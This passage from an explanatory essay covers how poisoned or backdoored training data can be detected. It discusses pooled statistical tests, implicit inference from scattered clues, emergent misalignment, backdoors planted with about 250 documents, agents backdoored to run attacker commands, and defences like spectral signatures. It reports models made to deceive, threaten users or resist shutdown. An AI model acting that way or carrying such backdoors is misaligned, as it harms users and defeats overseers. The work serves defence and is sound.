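The examiner also needs to know what normal files look like. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) points out that the law applies when the detector has perfect knowledge of normal files and the hider does not, an assumption researchers sometimes leave unstated. The assumption is demanding because pooling adds up the detector's errors as fast as it adds up evidence.

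Ker found this by testing other kinds of picture. On the original 14,000 photographs, the detector's estimates for pictures with no hidden data were too high by only 0.00018 of capacity on average. On some others, such as colour photographs that had never been compressed, the average error was often 0.005 or more. A detector with that error gives innocent pictures the same scores that a perfect detector would give pictures with 0.5% of their capacity filled. The pooled tests could detect much smaller amounts, so they raised false alarms for almost any large collection. Researchers had not worried about errors of this size before, because they hardly matter when testing a single picture.

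The problem gets worse as datasets grow. If a developer's estimate of the normal average is wrong by b standard deviations, a clean dataset of n examples will appear to be off by b√n standard errors. With 100 million examples, an error of 0.0005 standard deviations is enough to cause a false alarm at a threshold of five standard errors. A developer who tests an enormous dataset against a slightly wrong baseline will nearly always find something abnormal, whether or not the dataset is clean.

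Ker suggests several remedies. Retraining the detector on pictures from the right source removes the error, but the examiner may not have such pictures, and the size of the error varies between sources. Pevný and Ker, in *Universal Batch Steganalysis*, say that mismatches between cameras and between processing methods make every kind of steganalysis harder. The examiner can also decide on the largest error that seems possible and ignore any smaller shift, but will then miss small amounts of hidden data. Or the test can estimate the normal average from the suspect collection itself. It will then detect a cluster of unusual pictures, but not a small change made to all of them, because the estimate will include that change.

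For training data, the first remedy means having trusted reference data, and a lot of it. Take the 100,000 invented examples with a shift of 0.02 again, and suppose that the developer has to estimate the normal average from m reference examples. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(1/100,000 + 1/m)

With 10,000 reference examples, the shift is only 1.9 standard errors, down from 6.3, and more suspect data would never raise it above 2. With 100,000 reference examples, the shift is 4.5 standard errors.

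Some uncertainty about normal data does not shrink with more examples. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, studied a sender who wants to use a noisy line without an eavesdropper noticing the transmission. If everyone knows exactly how noisy the line is, the sender can send about √n bits in n uses. If the eavesdropper knows only that the noise lies within some range, the sender can send a number of bits proportional to n, because the extra disturbance could just as well come from a noisier line. Similarly, if clean web text differs by 0.05 standard deviations from one year to another, and a developer cannot say which year is the right comparison, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations does not prove tampering, even over a billion examples.

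The simple formula for the standard error also assumes that the scores are independent. Suppose the 100,000 examples come from 1,000 websites, 100 from each, and scores from the same website have a correlation of 0.05. The true standard error of the average is then 2.4 times as large as the formula suggests, and the shift falls from 6.3 standard errors to 2.6. Many web pages are copies or share a template or an author, so a developer who ignores these correlations will overstate the evidence in either direction.

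### Detection without location

After a pooled test correctly detects that a dataset contains bad examples, the developer still has to locate them, which can be impossible even when detection is easy. If somebody had raised the scores of only half of the 100,000 examples by 0.04 each, the average would still be 6.3 standard errors too high. Yet even an example with a score of 3, higher than about 99.9% of normal scores, would have only a 53% chance of being one of the altered ones.

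Statisticians have studied the harder case, in which bad examples are rare, with a simple model. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, build on earlier work by Yuri Ingster and suppose that the scores follow the mixture

(1 − ε)N(0, 1) + εN(τ, 1)

where N(0, 1) is the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and N(τ, 1) is the same curve moved up by τ. A fraction ε of the examples are bad, and τ says how far they typically stand out. If ε is zero, the dataset is clean.

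Suppose a dataset of one million examples contains 1,000 bad ones and τ is 2. A per-example filter that rejects every score above 3 catches about 159 bad examples and passes the other 841. It also rejects about 1,350 normal examples, which make up nearly nine in ten of its rejections. But the filter rejects about 1,507 examples in total, compared with an expected 1,350 for a clean dataset of the same size. The clean total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 37, so the excess is 4.3 standard deviations, which chance alone would rarely produce. A developer can therefore detect contamination from the total, even though the individual rejections could not establish it.

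The choice of cutoff affects detection and location differently:

| Cutoff | Flags expected in clean data | Flags expected with 1,000 bad examples | Bad examples caught | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 23,227 | 500 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,507 | 159 | 4.3 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 299 | 67 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 54 | 23 | 4.0 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 3.4 |

The best cutoff for detection is higher than 2, where the bad examples' scores are centred, because normal scores thin out much faster than bad ones as the cutoff rises. Donoho and Jin prove that in very large datasets with weak signals, the best cutoff is twice the shift, which would be 4 here. This dataset is small enough that the best cutoff is a little lower.

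No cutoff reliably separates the bad examples from the normal ones. An example is more likely to be bad than normal only if it scores above about 4.45, and only 7 of the 1,000 bad examples do. Removing everything above 3 would discard very little data but leave 841 bad examples. Even a small number of remaining bad examples can be enough for an attack to succeed, as happened in one of the TraceGuard tests.

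### Higher criticism

A developer rarely knows in advance which cutoff to use. The solution that Donoho and Jin developed goes back to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level. An older colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole body of tests with the statistic

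HC = √n · (fraction significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

and called this second look "higher criticism". In the story it comes to −0.43, so the psychologist has no evidence of anything. In the dataset of a million examples with a cutoff of 3, α is 0.00135 and HC is the 4.3 standard deviations in the table.

Donoho and Jin calculate HC at every level from zero up to some limit and take the largest value. A high value is more likely to occur by chance when many levels are tried, so the threshold has to be higher than for a single cutoff. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) found by simulation that a slightly modified version of the largest value exceeds 3.3 in 5% of clean datasets with 125,000 scores, and 4.0 in 1% of them. These thresholds rise very slowly with the size of the dataset. The same article reports 100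 simulations with the numbers used above, a million scores with one in a thousand shifted by 2. The results for clean and contaminated data were well separated.

Simpler tests do worse on this dataset. The 1,000 bad examples raise the average score by only 0.002, or two standard errors. A test that uses only the highest score, with a threshold that 5% of clean datasets would exceed, detects the contamination less than half the time.

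Higher criticism, like other pooled tests, depends on a correct model of normal data. Donoho and Jin applied it to the activity of 3,571 genes in patients with two types of leukaemia, to see whether any genes differed between the types. In simulations that assumed bell-shaped normal scores, the probability of getting such a high result by chance was about 0.00005. They also used a more realistic model of chance, shuffling the patients' data to create artificial datasets with no real differences. This raised the probability about 200-fold, to about 0.01, so the result still counts as evidence but is much weaker.

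### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin also describe exactly how strong and how common bad examples have to be before anyone can detect them. They write the fraction of bad examples as ε = n^(−β) and the shift as τ = √(2r·log n). The number β measures rarity. At β = 1/2 there are about √n bad examples, which is 1,000 in a million, and at β = 1 there is about one. The number r measures strength. At r = 1, a typical bad example scores about as high as the highest of the n normal ones. Ingster's result, in this notation, is that as n grows, reliable detection is possible if r is greater than

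ρ*(β) = β − 1/2 when β is between 1/2 and 3/4

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is between 3/4 and 1

and impossible if r is smaller. Below this boundary, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of even the best possible test add up to nearly 1, which is what guessing would achieve. Above it, the two rates together fall towards zero. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary without being told ε or τ. Looking only at the highest score is just as good when bad examples are very rare, with β above 3/4, but it misses weaker signals that are more common.

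Location has a separate and higher boundary. By Bayes' rule, an example is more likely to be bad than normal if its score is above roughly

τ/2 + log(1/ε)/τ

Most bad examples score that high only if τ² is greater than 2·log(1/ε), or equivalently if r is greater than β. In the wide region between the two boundaries, a developer can know that a dataset is contaminated but not which examples are bad. For example, if 250 examples in 100 million are bad, β is 0.7. Detecting the contamination becomes possible in principle when the shift is above about 2.7 standard deviations, but most of the bad examples do not stand out until it is above about 5.1.

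The gap is narrower if the developer knows where each example came from. *Steganographer Identification* (Wu, 2019) describes the problem of finding which of many people is hiding messages when each has sent many files. Testing the files one by one can produce so many false alarms that the person hiding messages is lost among them. Most recent methods therefore treat each person's files as a set and look for the set that differs most from the others. Suppose that the million training examples came from 1,000 contributors, each of whom supplied 1,000, and that one contributor supplied all the bad ones. That contributor's average score would be 63 standard errors too high, and the developer would have located every bad example at once. If each contributor had instead supplied one bad example, grouping the examples by contributor would not help.

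### Rare examples in very large datasets

When k of n examples are bad, p is k/n, so the evidence from the square root law is of order k²χ²/n. Apart from a factor of two, this is the relative entropy between the clean dataset and the contaminated one. Suppose all the bad examples share a feature, such as an unusual phrase, that appears in a fraction q of normal examples. For that feature, χ² is about 1/q. A clean dataset contains the feature about nq times, with a standard deviation of about √(nq), and the bad examples add about k more. The excess is about k/√(nq) standard deviations, and squaring that gives k²/(nq), which is about k²χ²/n, the same as the evidence above.

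Suppose an invented dataset of 100 million examples contains 250 bad ones. The number is realistic, because researchers have planted backdoors in language models with as few as 250 documents. With these numbers, k²/n is 0.000625, so χ² has to be about 1,600 for the excess to reach one standard deviation, and over 14,000 for it to reach three. If the bad examples share a phrase that appears in 1 in 1,000 normal examples, the developer would expect the phrase about 100,000 times, with a standard deviation of 316, so another 250 would not stand out. If the phrase appears in one normal example in a million, the developer expects it 100 times and finds it 350 times, an excess of 25 standard deviations.

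When the signal is a shift of τ in a score, χ² is e^(τ²) − 1, so a shift of 1 gives a χ² of 1.7 and a shift of 2 gives 54. A shift of 2 was easy to detect with 1,000 bad examples in a million, but it cannot be detected reliably here. The relative entropy for the whole dataset is at most 0.017, so by a standard inequality, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test on these scores add up to at least 0.9.

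For stronger signals, the formula can overstate how detectable contamination is. A large χ² may come mostly from scores so extreme that 250 bad examples are unlikely to include even one of them. In *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, Cai and Wu (2018) avoid this problem by using the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. As n grows, contamination is detectable if this distance between the normal distribution and the contaminated one is much larger than 1/n, and undetectable if it is much smaller. Their results apply to many kinds of data besides bell-shaped scores.

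A per-example filter can catch rare bad examples if they are conspicuous enough. If the 250 bad examples had a shift of 7, a filter with a cutoff of 5.5 would catch about 233 of them and reject only about 2 of the 100 million normal examples. The bad examples would raise the average score by less than a fifth of a standard error, too little to detect. For the 100,000 examples with a shift of 0.02, the filter was useless but the average was decisive. So developers need pooled tests for faint signals that many examples share, and per-example checks for strong signals in a few. Neither method reliably catches signals that are both rare and faint, like the 250 examples with a shift of 2.

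However, they escape only on the score in question. Suppose bad examples were rare and faint by every possible measurement, with a relative entropy of 0.017 for their full contents and not just for one score. The limit of 0.9 on the combined error rates would then apply to every calculation on the dataset, including training the model and testing how it behaves. The bad examples could raise the probability of an unacceptable model by at most 9 percentage points. An attack that works reliably must therefore leave strong evidence somewhere in the data, and the hard part for the defender is finding the measurement that shows it.

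Checking many counts raises the threshold for detection surprisingly little. A developer who checks one count and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs an excess of 1.6 standard deviations. With a million different counts and the same overall risk, the threshold rises only to about 5.3, and the phrase that appeared 350 times instead of 100 would still exceed it. But the developer must have counted that phrase and must know how often it appears in normal data.

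## Harmless facts that teach something harmful together

Counting a phrase works when the bad examples share it, but documents can also imply a fact together without sharing any wording. A developer may remove every statement of that fact and still leave enough clues for a model to work it out, even though each clue looks ordinary on its own.

### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can infer a fact from clues spread across many training examples. They gave five cities, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place. They used only places at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer, and added noise to the distances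 so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

A single distance does very little to locate a city. A city 16,900 km from Sydney could be anywhere on a circle nearly 19,000 km long. A second distance leaves at most two possible points, and a third is normally enough to choose between them. No document identified City 50337 as Paris, so a filter that removed such documents would have removed nothing.

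After training, the researchers asked the models which city each code name stood for, a question that never appeared in the training data. The models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They also used what they had learned to choose between a typical food from the right country and foods from its neighbours, giving the right one a probability of 57%. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, calls this "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model reaches a conclusion by reasoning that appears nowhere in the text in front of it.

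Another test used coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on individual flips of one coin or the other, then asked them about the coin's bias. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, they could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probability it gave to 80%. Training had pooled the flips, much as Ker's tests pooled the scores of photographs.

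The models were unreliable, especially on more complicated patterns, and Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024's models were unlikely to make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared. Newer models are also better at a related skill, combining facts they already know without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of these two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones. This is only indirect evidence about hidden cities, because the model had learned each fact separately and the question specified which ones to combine.

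*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) proposes that the model already has an internal representation of Paris, which it uses to answer questions about the city, and that fine-tuning only has to connect the code name to it. If so, most of the knowledge comes from the model's earlier training, and the new documents supply the connection. Nobody could then judge what the model will learn from those documents without knowing what it has already learned.

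### Biographical details that add up to a person

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training on harmless facts can change a model's character as well as its knowledge. They fine-tuned a model on 90 innocuous details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music and philosophy. None of the details named him or concerned politics. The resulting model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. In another version of the experiment, about 70 details were enough. Evans described the work in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

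The details are harmless separately, but together they can identify someone. Suppose that one person in ten shares each detail, and that the details are independent. Each then fits about 800 million people, but ten of them together fit, on average, fewer than one person on Earth. A model trained on a wide range of text can make the identification and connect it to everything else it has learned about the person.

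Evans called the set-up contrived and said it was unclear whether the same thing would happen by accident. A milder case did occur accidentally, when the team trained models to answer requests for a bird's name with names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. Some of the models began to behave as if they lived in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing old-fashioned views about women. The researchers do not yet understand why only some models show the effect.

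Proportions can matter even when the details are not about one person. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, and adding more about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A filter could hardly reject every article or story about an AI that goes wrong, and a developer would not want it to, because models need to learn about such failures.

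### Narrow flaws with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly in general. In the original experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on requests for programming help, paired with answers containing security flaws that nobody mentioned. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice, deceived users or praised Nazis, though nothing in the training data concerned such subjects.

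The researchers also tried secure code, which did not have this effect. Insecure code mostly did not have it either when the user had asked for it, say for a computer security class. So the effect seems to depend on the answer putting an unsuspecting user at risk. Later experiments found weaker versions of the effect with less obviously harmful data. Evans mentions a dataset in which the model recommends notoriously bad films, though he doubts whether the result should be called by the same name.

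Insecure code is a weaker counterexample to per-example filtering than the biographical details, because each example contains a flaw that a judge who knows enough about security can find. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that even a simple harmfulness rating could identify examples that contributed heavily to the misalignment, and that filtering by such per-example scores could substantially reduce it. However, a developer who treats security flaws as a quality problem might tolerate a few thousand of them, expecting at worst a model that writes careless code.

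The spread may also be less mysterious than it first appeared. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) represented each question and each training example as a point inside the model. They then measured how far each question was from the average of the training examples, which is a property of the whole dataset. The closer a question was to that average, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers to it tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil.

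Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. The two rates followed the approximate rule

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the rate in the training subject, q is the rate in another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same α and β fitted models of different sizes and from different companies. When the researchers predicted a model's unsafe rates from a line fitted to the other models, the line typically explained about two-thirds of the variation. A developer could use this to estimate how far a known fault will spread, but only after training a model and measuring p.

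### Judges that read many examples together

As Evans concedes, anyone who read all 90 biographical details together might well recognise Hitler, although a more obscure figure would be harder to spot. A developer could therefore show the judge many examples at once, or tell it what theme to look for. Both precautions are sensible, but a judge shown many examples at once is checking the collection rather than individual examples, like the judge that kept a tally of hires.

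A judge that is told which theme to look for can still check examples one at a time, but it will have to reject much harmless material. Suppose one in ten personal details in a dataset is true of Hitler, and the judge removes them all. If the developer is worried about 20 such people, and each independently matches one detail in ten, only 0.9²⁰ of the details survive, or about 12%. Removing them also doesn't protect against anyone outside those 20.

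A judge can read a whole dataset and still miss the problem. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that each made a model more likely to show some unexpected behaviour, such as threatening users or resisting shutdown. They asked 21 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of a sample of 64. The participants could read all of the roughly 150 examples in each dataset and had eight behaviours to choose from. In 63% of trials, they chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Guessing would have scored 50%, since many datasets caused several of the behaviours.

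A leading language model was right in 86% of trials, which suggests that automated audits are worth running. Much of its advantage over the human experts came from how often it answered "resisting shutdown". Two-thirds of the datasets had that effect, so always giving that answer would have scored slightly better than the experts did. Under a stricter rule that counted only the behaviour each dataset was built to cause, the model scored 57% and the experts 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. In 20% of all the datasets, none of the three model auditors identified the intended behaviour.

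These figures probably understate how well auditors would do on ordinary data, because Ye and colleagues looked for datasets whose effects were hard to predict. Many of the effects were also modest, and some did not recur when the researchers trained on the same data again. Still, unintended effects do occur in practice. According to the paper, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills that turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest.

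A model can also learn less from reading a dataset than from training on it. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the distance statements into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model essentially failed to identify the cities. They did not let it write out its reasoning, so a newer auditor that can reason at length should do better. An auditor can do better still by examining the trained model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an AI auditor on harmful fine-tuning datasets that ordinary content moderation had passed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor detected 23.1% of them when it could view only the training data, and 56.2% when it also had other tools, including the ability to question the model before and after fine-tuning.

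### How many documents to read together

An auditor can read 150 examples together, but a pretraining corpus is far too large for that, so the developer has to decide which documents to group. Nobody can check every possible group, because a corpus of a million documents contains about 500 billion pairs, 3 × 10⁵³ groups of ten and more than 10⁴⁰¹ groups of 90. A set of n documents has 2ⁿ subsets, so each additional document doubles the number.

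Checking small groups would not be enough, because a group has to be large enough to support the inference. Three exact distances can identify a city, but telling the two coins apart needed 122 flips. A judge who saw only ten flips at a time would identify the right coin about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Checking every possible group of ten would not help unless the judge also combined the results.

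Checking random batches is little better than checking single examples when the clues are rare. If 90 biographical details are scattered among a million documents, fewer than one in ten batches of 1,000 will contain even one of them. Grouping documents by subject works well for the cities, since every statement about City 50337 contains that code name, but it might never put a person's favourite soup and favourite philosopher in the same group.

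Developers can avoid the search over subsets if they know which conclusions they want to keep out. For each conclusion, they can score how strongly every document supports it and add up the scores, as in a pooled test. With 10,000 conclusions and a million documents, this takes 10 billion scores, which requires a lot of compute but is possible with a small classifier. The method will miss any conclusion that is not on the list. It also needs reference data for comparison, because any large corpus will contain many details that happen to be true of Hitler.

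Even a correct verdict on one group of examples may not hold once the group is part of a larger dataset. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) repeated the bird-name experiment with a cue attached to the outdated names. A model trained on those examples alone answered in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time when the cue was present. The rate rose to 71.9% when the training data also included bird names still in use, without the cue. An auditor testing the two groups separately would have seen only a small effect from the outdated names and nothing wrong with the modern ones.

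## Backdoors planted with a few hundred documents

In the bird-name experiment, a cue made the model give the outdated answers. An attacker can plant a backdoor that works the same way by adding documents to the training data. Its cue, called a trigger, can make the model write anything from nonsense to a malicious program.

Ordinary performance tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes backdoored models as behaving normally under almost all conditions. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared a backdoored model with the original on eight standard tests, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. Trying more inputs at random hardly helps. If the trigger were three words in a row from a vocabulary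 of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to get through them.

### 250 documents, whatever the size of the dataset

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Under that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because poisoning 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens would mean planting 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of the dataset's size.

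The researchers pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 bad documents at random positions, and they trained every combination three times. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and continue normally otherwise. They chose this simple behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

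The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 bad documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 for every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the largest dataset, the 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000.

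Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of bad examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. The attack took more bad examples when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on the number of training steps that include bad examples, which would make sense because training averages each batch into a single step.

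For the image generators in *No Safe Dose*, by contrast, the proportion of unsafe images mattered, while repetition had little effect. Competition between examples probably explains the difference. Safe and unsafe images can both answer the same prompt, so a model learns how often to produce each. Clean documents don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no evidence against the response it learns from the 250 documents that do.

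### Fine-tuning and harder behaviours

The number of bad examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch to German, and the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the dataset held somewhere between 50 and 90 bad examples, whether it had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. They summarised these results with the formula

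success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of bad examples. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times as large needs only about five more bad examples for the same success rate. They warn that other formulas would fit the data too. The learning rate, the η in the training rule, mattered far more. With 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success varied from 20 to 90 depending on that one setting.

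The figure of 250 applies to one easy behaviour. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and later experiments suggest that they do. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments that tried to make a model with 4 billion parameters use software tools in ways its user had not asked for. No backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 bad examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of bad examples rather than their share of the data. Near the threshold, the outcome varied with the random seed and could not be predicted from the training error.

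*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an even harder attack, which aimed to make an agent issue an attacker's command. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from about 500,000 bad documents, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With the other kind, the figure was 10.5%, and in a single run with 2,500 bad documents it was 1.4%. That run used ten times as many bad documents as the gibberish experiments but barely produced an effect. All these datasets were the same size, so the experiment cannot show whether the number or the share of bad documents matters for this behaviour.

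Larger models seem to be more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer bad examples than one with 1.5 billion. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

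It is less clear how long a backdoor lasts. Clean training sometimes removes one, but a developer can't count on it. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly. It weakened much faster when they taught the model the opposite behaviour, answering German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples substantially cut the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5, though not to zero. But a developer can only do this after guessing what the attacker wanted. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training, and named this as a limit of the study. Hu and colleagues put their models through a full sequence of instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, and the success rate of their best backdoor stayed between 91% and 93%. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built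 to see* describes another backdoor, planted with as few as 90 examples, that still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

### How much a filter can afford to miss

Filters are still useful despite these results. If an attacker plants 250 documents and a filter catches 98% of them, five get through, and even 100 were too few in the gibberish experiments. To get 250 past that filter, the attacker would have to plant 12,500.

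If an attacker controls a fixed share of a corpus, a filter has to catch a larger fraction of the poisoned documents as the corpus grows. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection. In a corpus of 100 million documents, that share is 10,000 documents, and a filter has to catch more than 97.5% of them to let fewer than 250 through. In a corpus of 10 billion, it is a million documents, and the filter has to catch more than 99.975%. A developer can measure a filter's recall only on the kinds of bad document they already have, and an attacker will prefer some other kind. Pooled tests also get weaker, because the evidence k²χ²/n shrinks as n grows with k fixed.

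Some bad documents are easy to catch, though. A document that teaches a model to write gibberish has to contain gibberish, which any reasonable quality filter should flag. Souly and colleagues were studying how models learn and did not try to get their documents past a filter.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted texts in a dataset so that its owner could prove somebody had trained a model on it. The texts taught the model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared anywhere in the training data. Fewer than 0.005% of the tokens came from the planted texts. Searching the dataset for the secret would find nothing, but checking examples one at a time could still flag the planted texts, because they were strings of unrelated words and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality.

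Bouaziz and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the planted texts, which averaged 8.6 and never fell below 6.2, and concluded that a perplexity filter could remove them. They give no comparable figure for the clean text, so it is hard to tell how much clean text the filter would also remove. They did not try to disguise the planted texts and expect that others could disguise them better. Hu and colleagues found that bad documents can look like ordinary ones, with few signs for a filter to detect, so they think filters would need near-perfect recall.

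### Comparing examples with one another

If bad examples look normal one at a time, a developer can search for a group of them that resemble one another. The two best-known methods search a trained model's internal representations of the examples. Both assume that the model must represent the trigger strongly to act on it, so the bad examples should stand out in these representations even if they don't in the raw data.

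Tran, Li and Madry (2018) proposed the first in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They designed it for models that sort images into classes.

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the model's internal representation of each, a list of numbers hᵢ from a late layer.
3. Subtract the average representation h̄ and compute the covariance matrix, C = (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ, which describes how much the representations vary in every direction.
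4. Find the direction v in which they vary most, known as the top eigenvector of C.
5. Give each example the outlier score (v · (hᵢ − h̄))², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for the other labels, and train again.

The method works if v is the top direction because of the bad examples. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples with that label are bad, normal representations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the averages of the bad and normal groups are a distance Δ apart. Along the line between those averages, the bad examples add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance. If 500 of 5,000 images are bad and Δ is 4, they add 1.44, which easily makes this the top direction. If only 10 are bad, they add 0.03, and the top direction will probably reflect some harmless variation instead, such as the colour of the background.

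For 250 documents among 100 million, Δ would have to be about 630 standard deviations just to double the variance. A developer who knew the right direction could pick out bad examples that were just seven standard deviations away, but the covariance matrix would not reveal that direction. Pretraining documents also have no labels, so the developer needs some other way to divide them into groups small enough for the bad ones to noticeably affect the variance.

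Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from the same internal representations. For each label, a program sorts them into two clusters by assigning each to the cluster with the nearer average. The developer then treats the smaller cluster as suspect. The rationale is that the model labels normal images "dog" because of the dog and poisoned ones "dog" because of the trigger, so their representations should differ. But the program always produces two clusters, even in a clean dataset. If nine-tenths of a dataset's boats are on water and the rest are on trailers, the smaller cluster may be the boats on trailers.

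Han and colleagues tested activation clustering on 50,000 small photographs, using four backdoors that each altered 500 images without changing their labels. They also tested SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures that first estimates how normal representations vary, then rescales the representations so that harmless variation is less likely to dominate.

| Defence | Attack success, backdoor 1 | Backdoor 2 | Backdoor 3 | Backdoor 4 | Accuracy on normal images |
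|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93–95% |

Activation clustering almost eliminated one backdoor and did nothing to the other three. FLARE, which clusters representations from every layer of the model, stopped all four but discarded so much data that the resulting classifier was wrong about half the time.

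SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, requires the developer to know more beforehand. They sort defences by how much the developer must know. Activation clustering and spectral signatures need no verified examples. Other methods assume every label in the dataset is correct and look for examples whose neighbours have a different label. A third group needs a verified clean set of between 100 and 10,000 images, and the performance of methods in this group collapses if even 1% of that set is bad. A single bad image among 100 made one of them worse than random selection.

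SAGE needs only 22 verified images, 20 clean and two bad. It compares every other image with these 22 and takes a vote weighted by similarity. Against attacks that target one particular image and use no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 bad images and removed less than 2% of the photographs. The clean examples had to cover all ten classes evenly. When they were selected at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 good images instead of about 200. Somebody also has to find the two bad examples first, which may be feasible after an incident but is much harder before one.

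### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

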